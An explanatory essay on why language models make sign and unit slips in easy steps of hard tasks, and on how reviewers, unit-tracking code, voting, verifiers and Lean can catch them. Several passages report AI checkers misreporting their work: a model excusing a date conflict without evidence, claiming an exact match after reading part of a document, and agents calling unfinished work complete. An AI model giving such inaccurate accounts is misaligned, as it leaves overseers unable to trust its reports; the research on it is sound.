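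The models had almost no trouble with signs in plain arithmetic. Each did the same 48 subtraction problems, and together they got 237 of 240 right. It is tempting to conclude that the larger task caused the sign errors, but this control is too small to show that. Qwen2.5 72B made sign errors on 233 of 675 determinants, or about 35%. A four-by-four determinant worked out in full has about 28 places where a sign can go wrong (4 in the first expansion, 12 in the next and 12 in the final subtractions). If each is equally risky, the error rate $p$ per sign follows from

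$$1-(1-p)^{28} \approx 0.35 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1.5\%$$

A model with that error rate would get all 48 subtractions right about half the time. For Gemma 3 27B, which made sign errors on 266 of 4,050 determinants, the same calculation gives about 0.24% per sign. So the step-count explanation fits both the frequent errors in determinants and the near-perfect control. The estimate is rough because negative entries in the matrix add signs and the judges didn't count sign errors that came after another kind of error.

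However, models wrongly wrote a minus sign 1,037 times and a plus sign only 491 times. In Qwen2.5 72B, certain late layers made a minus sign more likely whichever sign was right, and at least one of them already did so before the model was trained as a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn this tendency from mathematical text, which marks negative numbers with a sign but usually leaves positive ones unmarked. If so, training and step count again combine to cause errors, because training makes each sign a little less reliable and the calculation contains dozens of signs.

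Tokenization seems to play little part. In Qwen2.5 72B, the token just before the sign was often biased towards a minus before any layer had processed it. But this bias disappeared in the middle layers, and the model settled on a sign only near the last layer.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to correct the errors. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies writing a minus sign and subtracted it at the layers that seemed to produce the sign. In Llama 3.3 70B, this reversed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in integration by parts, but it also removed all 24 of the correct ones they tested there and 131 of 138 correct ones in determinants. Replacing the model's internal activity with the average from correct solutions fixed almost none of the errors.

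In Phi-4, the same intervention reversed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in integration by parts, although its sign decisions were among the easiest to locate. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and the model's preference for the sign it wrote was much stronger, so changing a few layers made little difference. Knowing where a model determines a sign therefore doesn't give a developer a way to correct it. Correcting it would require an internal difference between wrong and right minus signs, and the researchers didn't find one.

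None of the five models is at the frontier. Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier test of 660 linear algebra problems in which Gemini 3.1 Pro made no sign errors.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet measured $R$ for an easy step inside a hard task that the model otherwise solves. Doing so would require problems with a known correct value at every stage, such as those in EngTrace, and several versions of each problem with the same numbers. For the pipe problem, the versions could be:

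| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Only the conversion of 30 litres per minute | The error rate of the step alone |
| The full text, but asking only for the flow in cubic metres per second | The effect of a longer text when the conversion is still the goal |
| The full problem | The error rate of the embedded step |
| The full problem with the flow already converted | How often the model solves the hard part |
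| The full problem with a reminder to convert, or with an irrelevant remark of the same length | The effect of stating the requirement |
| The full problem with regrouped digits, or with code for the arithmetic | The effect of how the model handles numbers |

If the conversion failed equally often in the first three versions, the step-count explanation would be enough. If it failed more often only in the full problem, and the reminder removed the difference, the attention explanation would fit best. If the error rate was already higher in the second version, the text's length would be the likelier cause. The pipe problem's numbers are too short to test tokenization well, so the set should also include problems with long decimals.

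People would have to confirm that each supposedly easy step is easy, and a checker would have to grade the hard part separately. A model that leaves out the factor of 60 in a unit conversion will get the wrong pressure loss even if its physics is correct, so the checker should test whether each later step follows from the model's own earlier numbers. It should also record whether the model wrote out the conversion, because unwritten steps may be less reliable.

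The experiment would need many attempts because the errors are rare. A researcher needs about 2,900 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 error in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 2.5 to 5 in 1,000 takes about 9,400 per version. These figures assume independent attempts, so repeated runs of the same problem would raise them. Some repetition is still necessary, because 30 runs with the same numbers can show whether a model fails a particular conversion every time or only occasionally.

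Testing the training explanation requires a separate experiment, such as comparing two small models, one trained with the trivial steps and one without. If the model trained without them did as well as the other on conversions alone but worse on conversions inside hard problems, lack of practice would be the cause.

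## What reviewers miss when they check only the hard parts

Without the results of that experiment, people who use models for serious work still have to decide which parts of a solution to check. An expert with limited time will usually start with the parts that look difficult.

### The case for checking the hard parts

Models now produce far more work than their users can read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how the company's own researchers use AI agents. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of activity for each researcher to review every day, although agents probably spend some of that time waiting for programs to finish.

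Conceptual errors also deserve an expert's attention more than slips do. If the model picks the wrong friction formula for the pipe, everything after it is wrong too, but the result may still look plausible. Any engineer would notice at a glance a slip that gives a water speed of 95 m/s. Gull and colleagues found that conceptual errors also become more common as engineering problems get harder, so they probably matter most in research-level work.

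The third argument comes from experience with people. An examiner who sees a student correctly work out whether a flow is turbulent can safely assume that the student knows how many seconds are in a minute. The hard skill builds on the easy one, so the examiner doesn't need to test both.

This is good evidence about what the student knows, and it probably carries over to frontier models, which can also give the number of seconds in a minute. But it rules out only mistakes, not slips. It justifies skipping the easy steps only if the steps that look hardest to the reviewer are the ones the model most often gets wrong.

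In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the reviewer's assumption on earlier and later models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project, all of which are now old. The tasks included addition, vocabulary, geography, and basic and advanced science questions, according to IBM's *Large(r) language models*. The results partly support the assumption, because questions that were easy for people were also easier for the models. But Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or human supervisors could spot the errors.

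Newer evidence gives less support for checking only the hard parts. On Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do worse on the kinds of task that people found easier. A reviewer's sense of difficulty can therefore be a poor guide to where models fail, even if the exam's selection of questions exaggerates the mismatch.

### What a perfect check of the hard step leaves behind

Checking only the hard parts can fail even if the reviewer ranks every step correctly. In the 60-step example, the hard step is by far the likeliest to fail, so a reviewer who has time for only one step should choose it. Suppose the reviewer judges that step perfectly, rejects every solution that gets it wrong and accepts the rest. The share of accepted solutions that are still wrong is

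$$1 - 0.995^{60} \approx 26\%$$

Without any review, 37% would be wrong. The check helps, but most of the errors get past it.

The 26% of accepted solutions that are wrong doesn't depend on how good the model is at the hard step. If a new version gets that step right 95% of the time instead of 85%, the share of wrong solutions before review falls from 37% to 30%, but the share after review is still 26%. Checking only the hard step therefore helps less as the model gets better at it, removing 4 percentage points of error instead of 11. If the model's accuracy on each easy step rises to 99.9%, only 6% of accepted solutions are wrong.

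Adding a few random checks of easy steps hardly changes this. If a solution has one wrong easy step among 60 and the reviewer checks $m$ of them at random, the chance of finding it is

$$P(\text{found}) = \frac{m}{60}$$

Six random checks find the error 10% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it takes 54. Across all accepted solutions, six checks reduce the share that are wrong from 26% to about 24%.

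Random checks work better when a solution contains several errors. If three of the 60 steps are wrong, six checks find at least one error 28% of the time. But if slips are independent and as rare as in this example, 86% of the solutions with any slips have exactly one.

Sampling is more useful for estimating how often a model fails. A team could check every step in a random sample of solutions. If it found no errors in about 300, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, at least for similar tasks and the same model version. But an engineer about to order a pump needs to know whether one particular solution is right, and a low failure rate doesn't establish that.

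### How to divide the time

A reviewer can compare checks by how much harm each one prevents per minute. For step $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance that the step is wrong, $L_i$ the cost if the error gets through, $d_i$ the chance that a check detects it and $c_i$ the time the check takes. The value of the check per minute is then

$$V_i = \frac{p_i \, d_i \, L_i}{c_i}$$

The reviewer starts with the most valuable check and works down the list until time runs out or the next check isn't worth the effort.

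Suppose that the hard step takes an expert 30 minutes to check and that the expert catches 70% of the errors in it. Each easy step takes 30 seconds, and the reviewer catches 95% of the slips. Any error ruins the answer, so $L_i$ is the same for all of them. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works:

| | Hard step | Easy steps, 0.5% wrong | Easy steps, 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
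| Chance of error | 15% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of detecting it | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Time per check | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Checking the easy steps catches more errors per hour than checking the hard step if the model gets more than about 0.18% of the easy steps wrong. At 0.5%, it catches almost three times as many, but at 0.1% the hard step should come first. The rough estimate from EngTrace for strong models was 0.13% to 0.43% per calculation, so the right order could differ between models.

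The rule also depends on how much checking the reviewer has already done. This table gives the share of accepted solutions that are still wrong:

| Time spent | Easy steps 0.5% wrong | Easy steps 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on the hard step | 30% | 11% |
| 30 minutes on all 60 easy steps | 16% | 15% |
| 60 minutes on the hard step, by two experts in turn | 27% | 7% |
| 30 minutes on each | 6% | 5% |

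A reviewer who has half an hour to check the work of a model that rarely slips on easy steps should spend it on the hard step. But a second half-hour is better spent on the easy steps in both cases, because the first expert has already caught most of the errors in the hard step. The third row is also optimistic, because it assumes that the second expert is no more likely than usual to miss an error the first one missed.

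So the rule still favours checking the hard parts when slips are rare, when there is time for only one check, or when a conceptual error would do much more damage. It also favours them when a computer has done the arithmetic. In Ran and colleagues' environmental science problems, for example, rereading the arithmetic would have caught few of the strong models' errors.

The damage an error does depends on what other people build on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved problems in mathematics. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI revised another 14 the same day. A reviewer who has time to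 check only a few signs should therefore choose the ones that other results depend on.

This case is only weak evidence about easy steps, because signs in advanced mathematics can depend on subtle conventions, so the error may have been hard to avoid. Only three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that counts only problems someone found within a day.

The biggest practical problem with the rule is that reviewers rarely know $p_i$. If they estimate it from how hard a step looks, they bring back the assumption the rule was supposed to replace. Reviewers can also overlook missing steps. Someone checking the pipe solution line by line can confirm that every line follows the right formula without noticing that none divides by 60, so the chance of detecting an omission may be much lower than 95%. A deliberate error could also pass for a slip, so reviewers shouldn't conclude that an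 error was accidental just because it is trivial.

### How well people catch errors

The 70% and 95% detection rates are assumptions, and the evidence on human supervisors is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones much more often gave a wrong answer that seemed sensible. Supervisors frequently overlooked such errors on difficult questions, according to the summary in *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision isn't the solution, because people rely on models too much and can't recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

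These findings also weaken the case for checking the hard parts. If supervisors often miss errors in difficult answers, an expensive check of the hard step may catch fewer errors than the reviewer expects. In the example, if the expert caught only 35% of the hard step's errors, the check would be worth half as much.

Still, Schellaert's conclusion goes further than the results require. The study tested how well people judged answers to separate questions. An engineer with a calculator and the full derivation is better equipped to check an answer, and organisations can change how their reviewers work.

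The 2023 experiment with management consultants suggests the same about work that requires judgement. On the task beyond GPT-4's abilities, seeing a fluent wrong answer apparently made the consultants less likely to find the correct solution. But the task was to analyse a business problem, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed a wrong unit.

Reviewers who do check the easy steps almost never find an error. If the model gets 0.5% of them wrong, a reviewer has to read 200 steps on average to reach the first error, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the average is 1,000 steps and more than eight hours. Few people would read the last of those steps as carefully as the first. Researchers use the term automation complacency for the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works.

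Checking the easy steps can still be worthwhile when the reviewer misses many of the slips. If the easy steps have an error rate of 0.5%, checking them catches more errors per hour than checking the hard step as long as the reviewer notices more than 35% of the slips. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer would have to notice about 88%.

### When work grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

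The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became less common and less detailed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
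| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a written human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7 even though their share fell. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. So reviewers kept doing careful reviews but couldn't do enough of them, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

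A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have skimmed it, or may have read every line and found nothing to object to. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

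The company also didn't see an obvious drop in quality. Engineers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence against the worry that thinner review lets many more errors through. But He and colleagues point out that both measures miss defects and incidents. A wrong unit in a rarely used function could stay in the code for months without anyone reversing the change.

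Open-source projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured the share of pull requests in AI research repositories on GitHub that had at least one formal review by someone other than the author. The share was steady at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. It fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the most automation.

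AI may not be the main reason for these differences. The 8-point gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The fleet operators also weren't typical contributors even before they had AI agents. Their review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, though it fell a lot after that.

Using AI to review the extra work doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed more than a thousand developers, and comparing their use of AI review with their difficulty handling the volume of reviews didn't support the idea that AI removes that difficulty. AI review may still help, because interviews suggested that developers with too much to review may be the ones who turn to it.

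In a September post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that people set the research priorities, judge "which ideas and results to pursue" and decide whether to deploy systems, which are all hard parts of the work. People also intervene in the details, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The November report gives agents' success rates without any human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also reports OpenAI's warning that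 researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

Rates like these give a rough value of $p$ for each kind of task, which helps a manager decide which tasks need the most review. They don't show which step failed. An agent that misdesigned the code and an agent that wrote good code with one wrong setting would both count among the 75% of failures. Some of the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report criticised the agents' research judgement, which suggests that conceptual errors are still common in the agents' research and that the hard parts still need an expert.

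### Hard benchmarks are spot-checks too

Developers and customers also review models as a whole, mainly by looking at benchmark scores. Current models solve most older tests, so attention has moved to benchmarks with very hard problems. A high score can lead reviewers to infer, as the examiner did, that a model that can solve these problems can surely do the simpler work around them.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models how this can mislead an organisation. A benchmark tests one mix of tasks, and each organisation has its own. If $b_i$ is the share of tasks of type $i$ in the benchmark, $w_i$ their share in the organisation's work and $\ell_i$ the average loss from errors on them, a simple version of the difference is

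$$\text{loss in use} - \text{loss on the benchmark} = \sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,\ell_i$$

A model fails more often in an organisation's work than on a benchmark when the organisation relies most on the tasks that the model handles worst. Suppose a model fails 5% of hard physics problems and 15% of long routine spreadsheets. It would fail 6% of a benchmark made up of 90% physics problems and 10% spreadsheets, but 14% of the tasks in an engineering office with the opposite mix. Gans stresses that this gap isn't noise, so an organisation can predict it by auditing its own mix of tasks before it commits to a model.

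Hard benchmarks penalize slips that spoil the final answer, but the score doesn't separate these slips from conceptual errors, so readers may take a slip for a lack of ability. Technical failures were common on the hard benchmarks in ErrorAtlas.

Problem length also matters. If a model gets each easy step right 99.5% of the time, slips ruin about 5% of exam questions with ten such steps, but 26% of projects with 60. A customer can't tell from a 95% exam score that about a quarter of the projects will fail.

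Benchmarks can also contain errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If correct solutions failed all of those tasks, a flawless model would score only about 70%. With that many tasks possibly faulty, a reader can't tell whether a lost point reflects a hard problem, a slip by the model or an error in the test.

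Gans recommends that developers report scores by category of task so that each organisation can weight them for its own use. Category scores would help the engineering office with its spreadsheets, but they wouldn't show how often a model solves the physics of a pipe and leaves out the 60, because both steps belong to the same task. A benchmark would have to report errors by type of step to show that.

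## Checks that cover the easy steps, and their limits

Few people can read hundreds of easy steps with full attention, but a computer can check many of them in under a second. These fast checks catch only some kinds of slip, and most slower checks depend on a model's judgement.

### Recomputing sums and tracking units

The check that needs the least computing power evaluates every equation in a solution and compares the result with what the model wrote. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that does this on an ordinary processor while the model is still writing. The system can check only equations that the model writes out. A model that omits the division by 60 in the pipe problem might write 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03 and then 0.03 ÷ (π × 0.01²) ≈ 95. Both calculations are correct, so the check would miss the error.

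*MedPhysBench* (2026) planted errors in medical physics calculations, and only 23% of them were arithmetic slips. Recomputing the arithmetic would miss the rest, which were omitted factors, wrong formulas and unit slips. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often each kind occurs in practice.

Dimensional analysis checks what kind of quantity each number represents. If the model writes the flow as 0.03 cubic metres and leaves out the time, dividing by the pipe's cross-section gives a length instead of a speed, and the check fails. But 0.03 cubic metres per second passes even if the model used the wrong factor to convert it from litres per minute, because both units measure volume per unit of time.

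A program can avoid the conversion slip if its numbers carry their units. Pint, one of the Python libraries covered in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026), does arithmetic on quantities such as "30 litres per minute" and converts between units itself. The model enters the flow and the diameter as the question gives them and requests a speed in metres per second, so it doesn't have to remember to divide by 60.

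In the programming language F#, however, programmers write each conversion factor by hand (Allen, 2026, *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*). F# checks the factor's unit label but not its number, so the correct 3.28 feet per metre and an incorrect 32.8 feet per metre both pass. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) reports an error of this kind in a widely used weather model, where an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result a trillion times too small.

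Allen's solution is to declare each factor once and let a program test whether the declarations agree. Suppose someone declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. The two routes from yards to metres then disagree:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.3048}{0.9} = 1.016 \neq 1$$

This test needs a second route. If the only declaration is that a yard is 0.9 metres, nothing contradicts it.

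Unit checks don't help when a number has the wrong label. If the model enters 30 litres per second, Pint converts that correctly and returns 95 m/s. Different quantities can also share a unit. *Torque not Work, Representing Kinds of Quantities* gives the example of torque (a turning force) and work (a form of energy), which reduce to the same base units. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a verifier that runs each step of a scientific solution and compares units with Pint. That verifier's unit check would accept a torque in place of an energy.

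An order-of-magnitude bound tests the result, so it can catch a mislabelled number. Water in ordinary pipework rarely flows faster than a few metres per second, so an engineer could reject any speed above 5 m/s. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) gives an AI grader a list of similar limits, including positive density and conservation of mass. Bounds miss errors that leave the result plausible, such as using the pipe's diameter as its radius.

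Here is how the checks handle five ways of getting the speed wrong:

| Error | Speed | Recomputed sums | Dimensional analysis | Units carried in code | 5 m/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 0.03 m³, with no unit of time | 95 (in metres) | Missed | Caught | Prevented | Caught |
| Converts 30 L/min to 0.03 m³/s | 95 m/s | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Caught |
| Divides 0.03 by 60 and gets 0.005 | 16 m/s | Caught | Missed | Prevented | Caught |
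| Enters 30 L/s instead of 30 L/min | 95 m/s | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Enters the diameter as the radius | 0.4 m/s | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Software tools also reduce calculation errors in much harder work. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on research in theoretical physics, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The benefit varied between models. GLM made more errors overall with tools, though it also gave more final answers. Code doesn't help a model that fails to run it or miscopies the result, as happened with the long additions in Bie and colleagues' study.

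### Majority voting

Another check is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works well against random slips. Take the 60-step task and suppose the model always gets the hard step right, so that a single attempt fails 26% of the time because of slips. If attempts fail independently, the chance that at least five out of nine are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.26^k \times 0.74^{9-k} \approx 5.7\%$$

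The real failure rate would be lower because different slips usually produce different wrong answers, so the right answer can win with fewer than five votes.

Voting doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time. If all failures came from such errors, the failure rate would stay at 26%. If half did, nine votes would reduce the rate to about 13.5%.

Partly shared errors also limit what extra votes can add. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of $n$ is worth when the correlation between their errors is $\gamma$:

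$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how often models repeat their errors by having two Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times with written reasoning and eight times without. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so voting still helped. Across the eight models in the study, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning.

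Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) cites a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. When the researchers reworded the questions, 60% of the errors stayed largely the same. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as expected by chance, so voting across different models doesn't fully solve the problem.

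In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But errors about the law are mostly mistakes rather than slips, and voting should work better against slips.

### When a model checks its own work

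A self-check can use less compute than nine attempts, but the model may miss a wrong number and build on it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish. Some of these partial solutions contained a planted error, such as a false sum or a change of units partway through.

One problem is to find how many minutes David needs to wash 64 windows. The planted line gave the time as 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, and GPT-4o mini answered 9,600. On a similar problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the wrong unit, recomputed the time in minutes and got the right answer.

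| Model | Correct, original steps | Correct, changed unit | Correct, original steps | Correct, false sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The unit results probably exaggerate the problem, because the planted value was a correct quantity in a different unit and many questions didn't specify the answer's unit. With 100 problems per test, only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant. Aravindan and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the unit changes, which may have made the changes easier for that model to spot.

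These models had to continue a solution without being told to check it. But even an explicit instruction to check doesn't guarantee a proper check. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents write and verify analysis tasks based on public documents such as company filings. They then took the record of one finance task and had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, redo each of 81 steps.

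At one step, a report's cover was dated June 15, but the file's metadata showed that it became public on June 16. The model detected the conflict, attributed it to an upload delay without evidence, and let the task pass. At another step, it read about 20,000 of a document's 25,000 characters and reported that the text matched the source exactly. Like the agents that declared unfinished engineering work complete, it treated an unfinished check as finished.

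Qwen3.8-27B's output was usable without changes at 27 of the 81 steps, compared with 57 for the original run, which mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Chen and colleagues checked Qwen's work directly but judged the original work by whether problems surfaced later. It also covers only one task.

A stronger model can also notice a problem and carry on. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 accepted 12 flawed problems about beams in one version of the test, although it stated the violation in six of those replies. When the prompt gave the relevant limit, it accepted only one. So asking a model to compare a result with a particular limit is probably a better check than asking it to look for errors.

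Self-checks fail mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a model misjudging its answer were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

### Step-level verifiers

A separate model, called a verifier, can judge the solution instead. Verifiers that judge each step learn from examples of right and wrong steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get these examples. People can label each step. A model can continue the solution from a given step several times, and the step gets a good label if the continuations reach the right answer. Or another model can judge the step directly. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of human labels, the labels for each solution stop at its first error, so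 a verifier trained on them doesn't learn whether later steps corrected it.

The usual test for verifiers is *ProcessBench* (2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems. The verifier has to find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. A verifier that approved everything would get a perfect score on the correct solutions, so researchers also measure how often it finds the error in the flawed ones.

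Many verifiers accept too many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier accepted 69% of wrong steps on another test, PRMBench, and rejected only 4% of correct ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A verifier trained on such data can score well by approving whatever looks plausible.

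Agrawal and colleagues then trained the verifier to compare a right step with a wrong one at the same point in a solution. It now accepted 47% of wrong steps, but it also rejected 13% of right ones.

False approvals do more harm than false rejections when a developer generates many solutions and uses a verifier to choose one. If a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the verifier accepts all of those and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, then the chance of choosing a right solution can't exceed

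$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

In the 60-step example, 63% of solutions are right. A verifier that accepts half of the wrong ones raises this to 77%, and generating more solutions doesn't raise it further. A verifier that wrongly rejects some right solutions but accepts no wrong ones has no such limit, because more attempts will eventually produce a right solution that it accepts.

Newer general-purpose models do better than that Qwen verifier. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones) ranging from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller open models accepted flawed proofs more often.

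### Showing the second model less

How many errors the second model catches also depends on what it is shown. In *MedPhysBench*, GPT-6 Luna detected 98.6% of 143 planted errors when it saw only the final result and 89.5% when it saw the whole worksheet. A likely explanation is that the worksheet let it follow the steps it was given instead of working out the answer itself.

Chen and colleagues found something similar. In their system, a second agent works out the conclusions from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's analysis, and a third agent compares the two. When they replaced the second agent with an inspector that read the first analysis and looked for faults, it found only 57% of 133 defects that the independent reproduction had exposed.

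This comparison favours reproduction because it leaves out defects that only an inspector would have found. The inspector also found most of the numerical errors. Many of the defects it missed were in internally consistent analyses, although the evidence supported another reasonable answer. Reading the work may therefore be enough to find a wrong sum, while a fresh solution is more useful for finding a missing step or a misread input.

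Using a different model may matter less. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the strongest second-model reviewers had an F1 score of about 32%, which combines the share of defects they found with the share of their reports that were correct. The best comparison condition scored 28.6%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Adding more reviewers also has limited value. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges amount to only about two independent votes. Asking the reviewer specifically about omissions can help, as it did with Shin's radiology reports.

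### Proof checkers

For mathematics, the strictest check is a proof checker such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a wrong sign invalidates an argument, as in the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, the checker will reject the formal version. Allen used Lean to verify the theory behind his unit system. He found a bug that every test had missed, but only when he tried to prove a general law that the faulty code violated.

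Lean can't check that a formal statement matches what its author meant. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, documents three wrong statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. That works if the curve starts at the rectangle's height and only falls, but this curve could also rise. In all three cases, the AI agent kept reporting that the proof was incomplete and proposed ever larger rewrites. A person eventually constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were false.

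The unfinished proofs were a warning in these cases, because Lean can't accept a proof of a false statement. There is no such warning when a statement is true but has the wrong meaning. *AIProver* (2026) tells its agents to choose the type of number carefully, because a statement can be valid in Lean even if the type is wrong. For example, Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 30 ÷ 60 is 0. Likewise, a theorem about a pipe with a flow of 0.03 cubic metres per second could be valid but describe a different pipe from the one intended.

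Some of this review can be automated. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent tries to prove each statement and searches for a counterexample if it gets stuck. The review also compares the statement with the original textbook, the only one of these checks that can catch a statement that is true but has the wrong meaning. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person read every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

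### Which checks to combine

For a calculation such as the pipe problem, a good combination of checks is code that tracks units, a limit on the result, and a fresh solution from a model that sees only the question. The code prevents the conversion slip, and the limit catches a flow entered in litres per second. The fresh solution may reveal that the first model used the diameter as the radius, which all the mechanical checks miss. A person should also compare the program's inputs with the question. Checking the water's speed means reading two numbers and their labels, which takes a few seconds.

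*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that combines checks in a similar way for buildings. The system first tests the simulation software on standard cases with known answers. It then looks for misread inputs, such as a span confused with a total length, before running the compute-intensive simulation. Finally, it compares the results with the limits in the building code.

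Code needs tests based on the specification, including its small requirements about file names, column names and units. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, it can build the same misreading into both. Code that passes its tests can still contain physical errors. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), models wrote scripts to simulate how atoms move. One request gave distances partly in nanometres and partly in multiples of the crystal's spacing, while the simulation program read every length in angstroms (tenths of a nanometre). A script by Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the automated checks but failed human review on physical grounds. Someone who understands the simulation should check its output, even if the code runs without errors.

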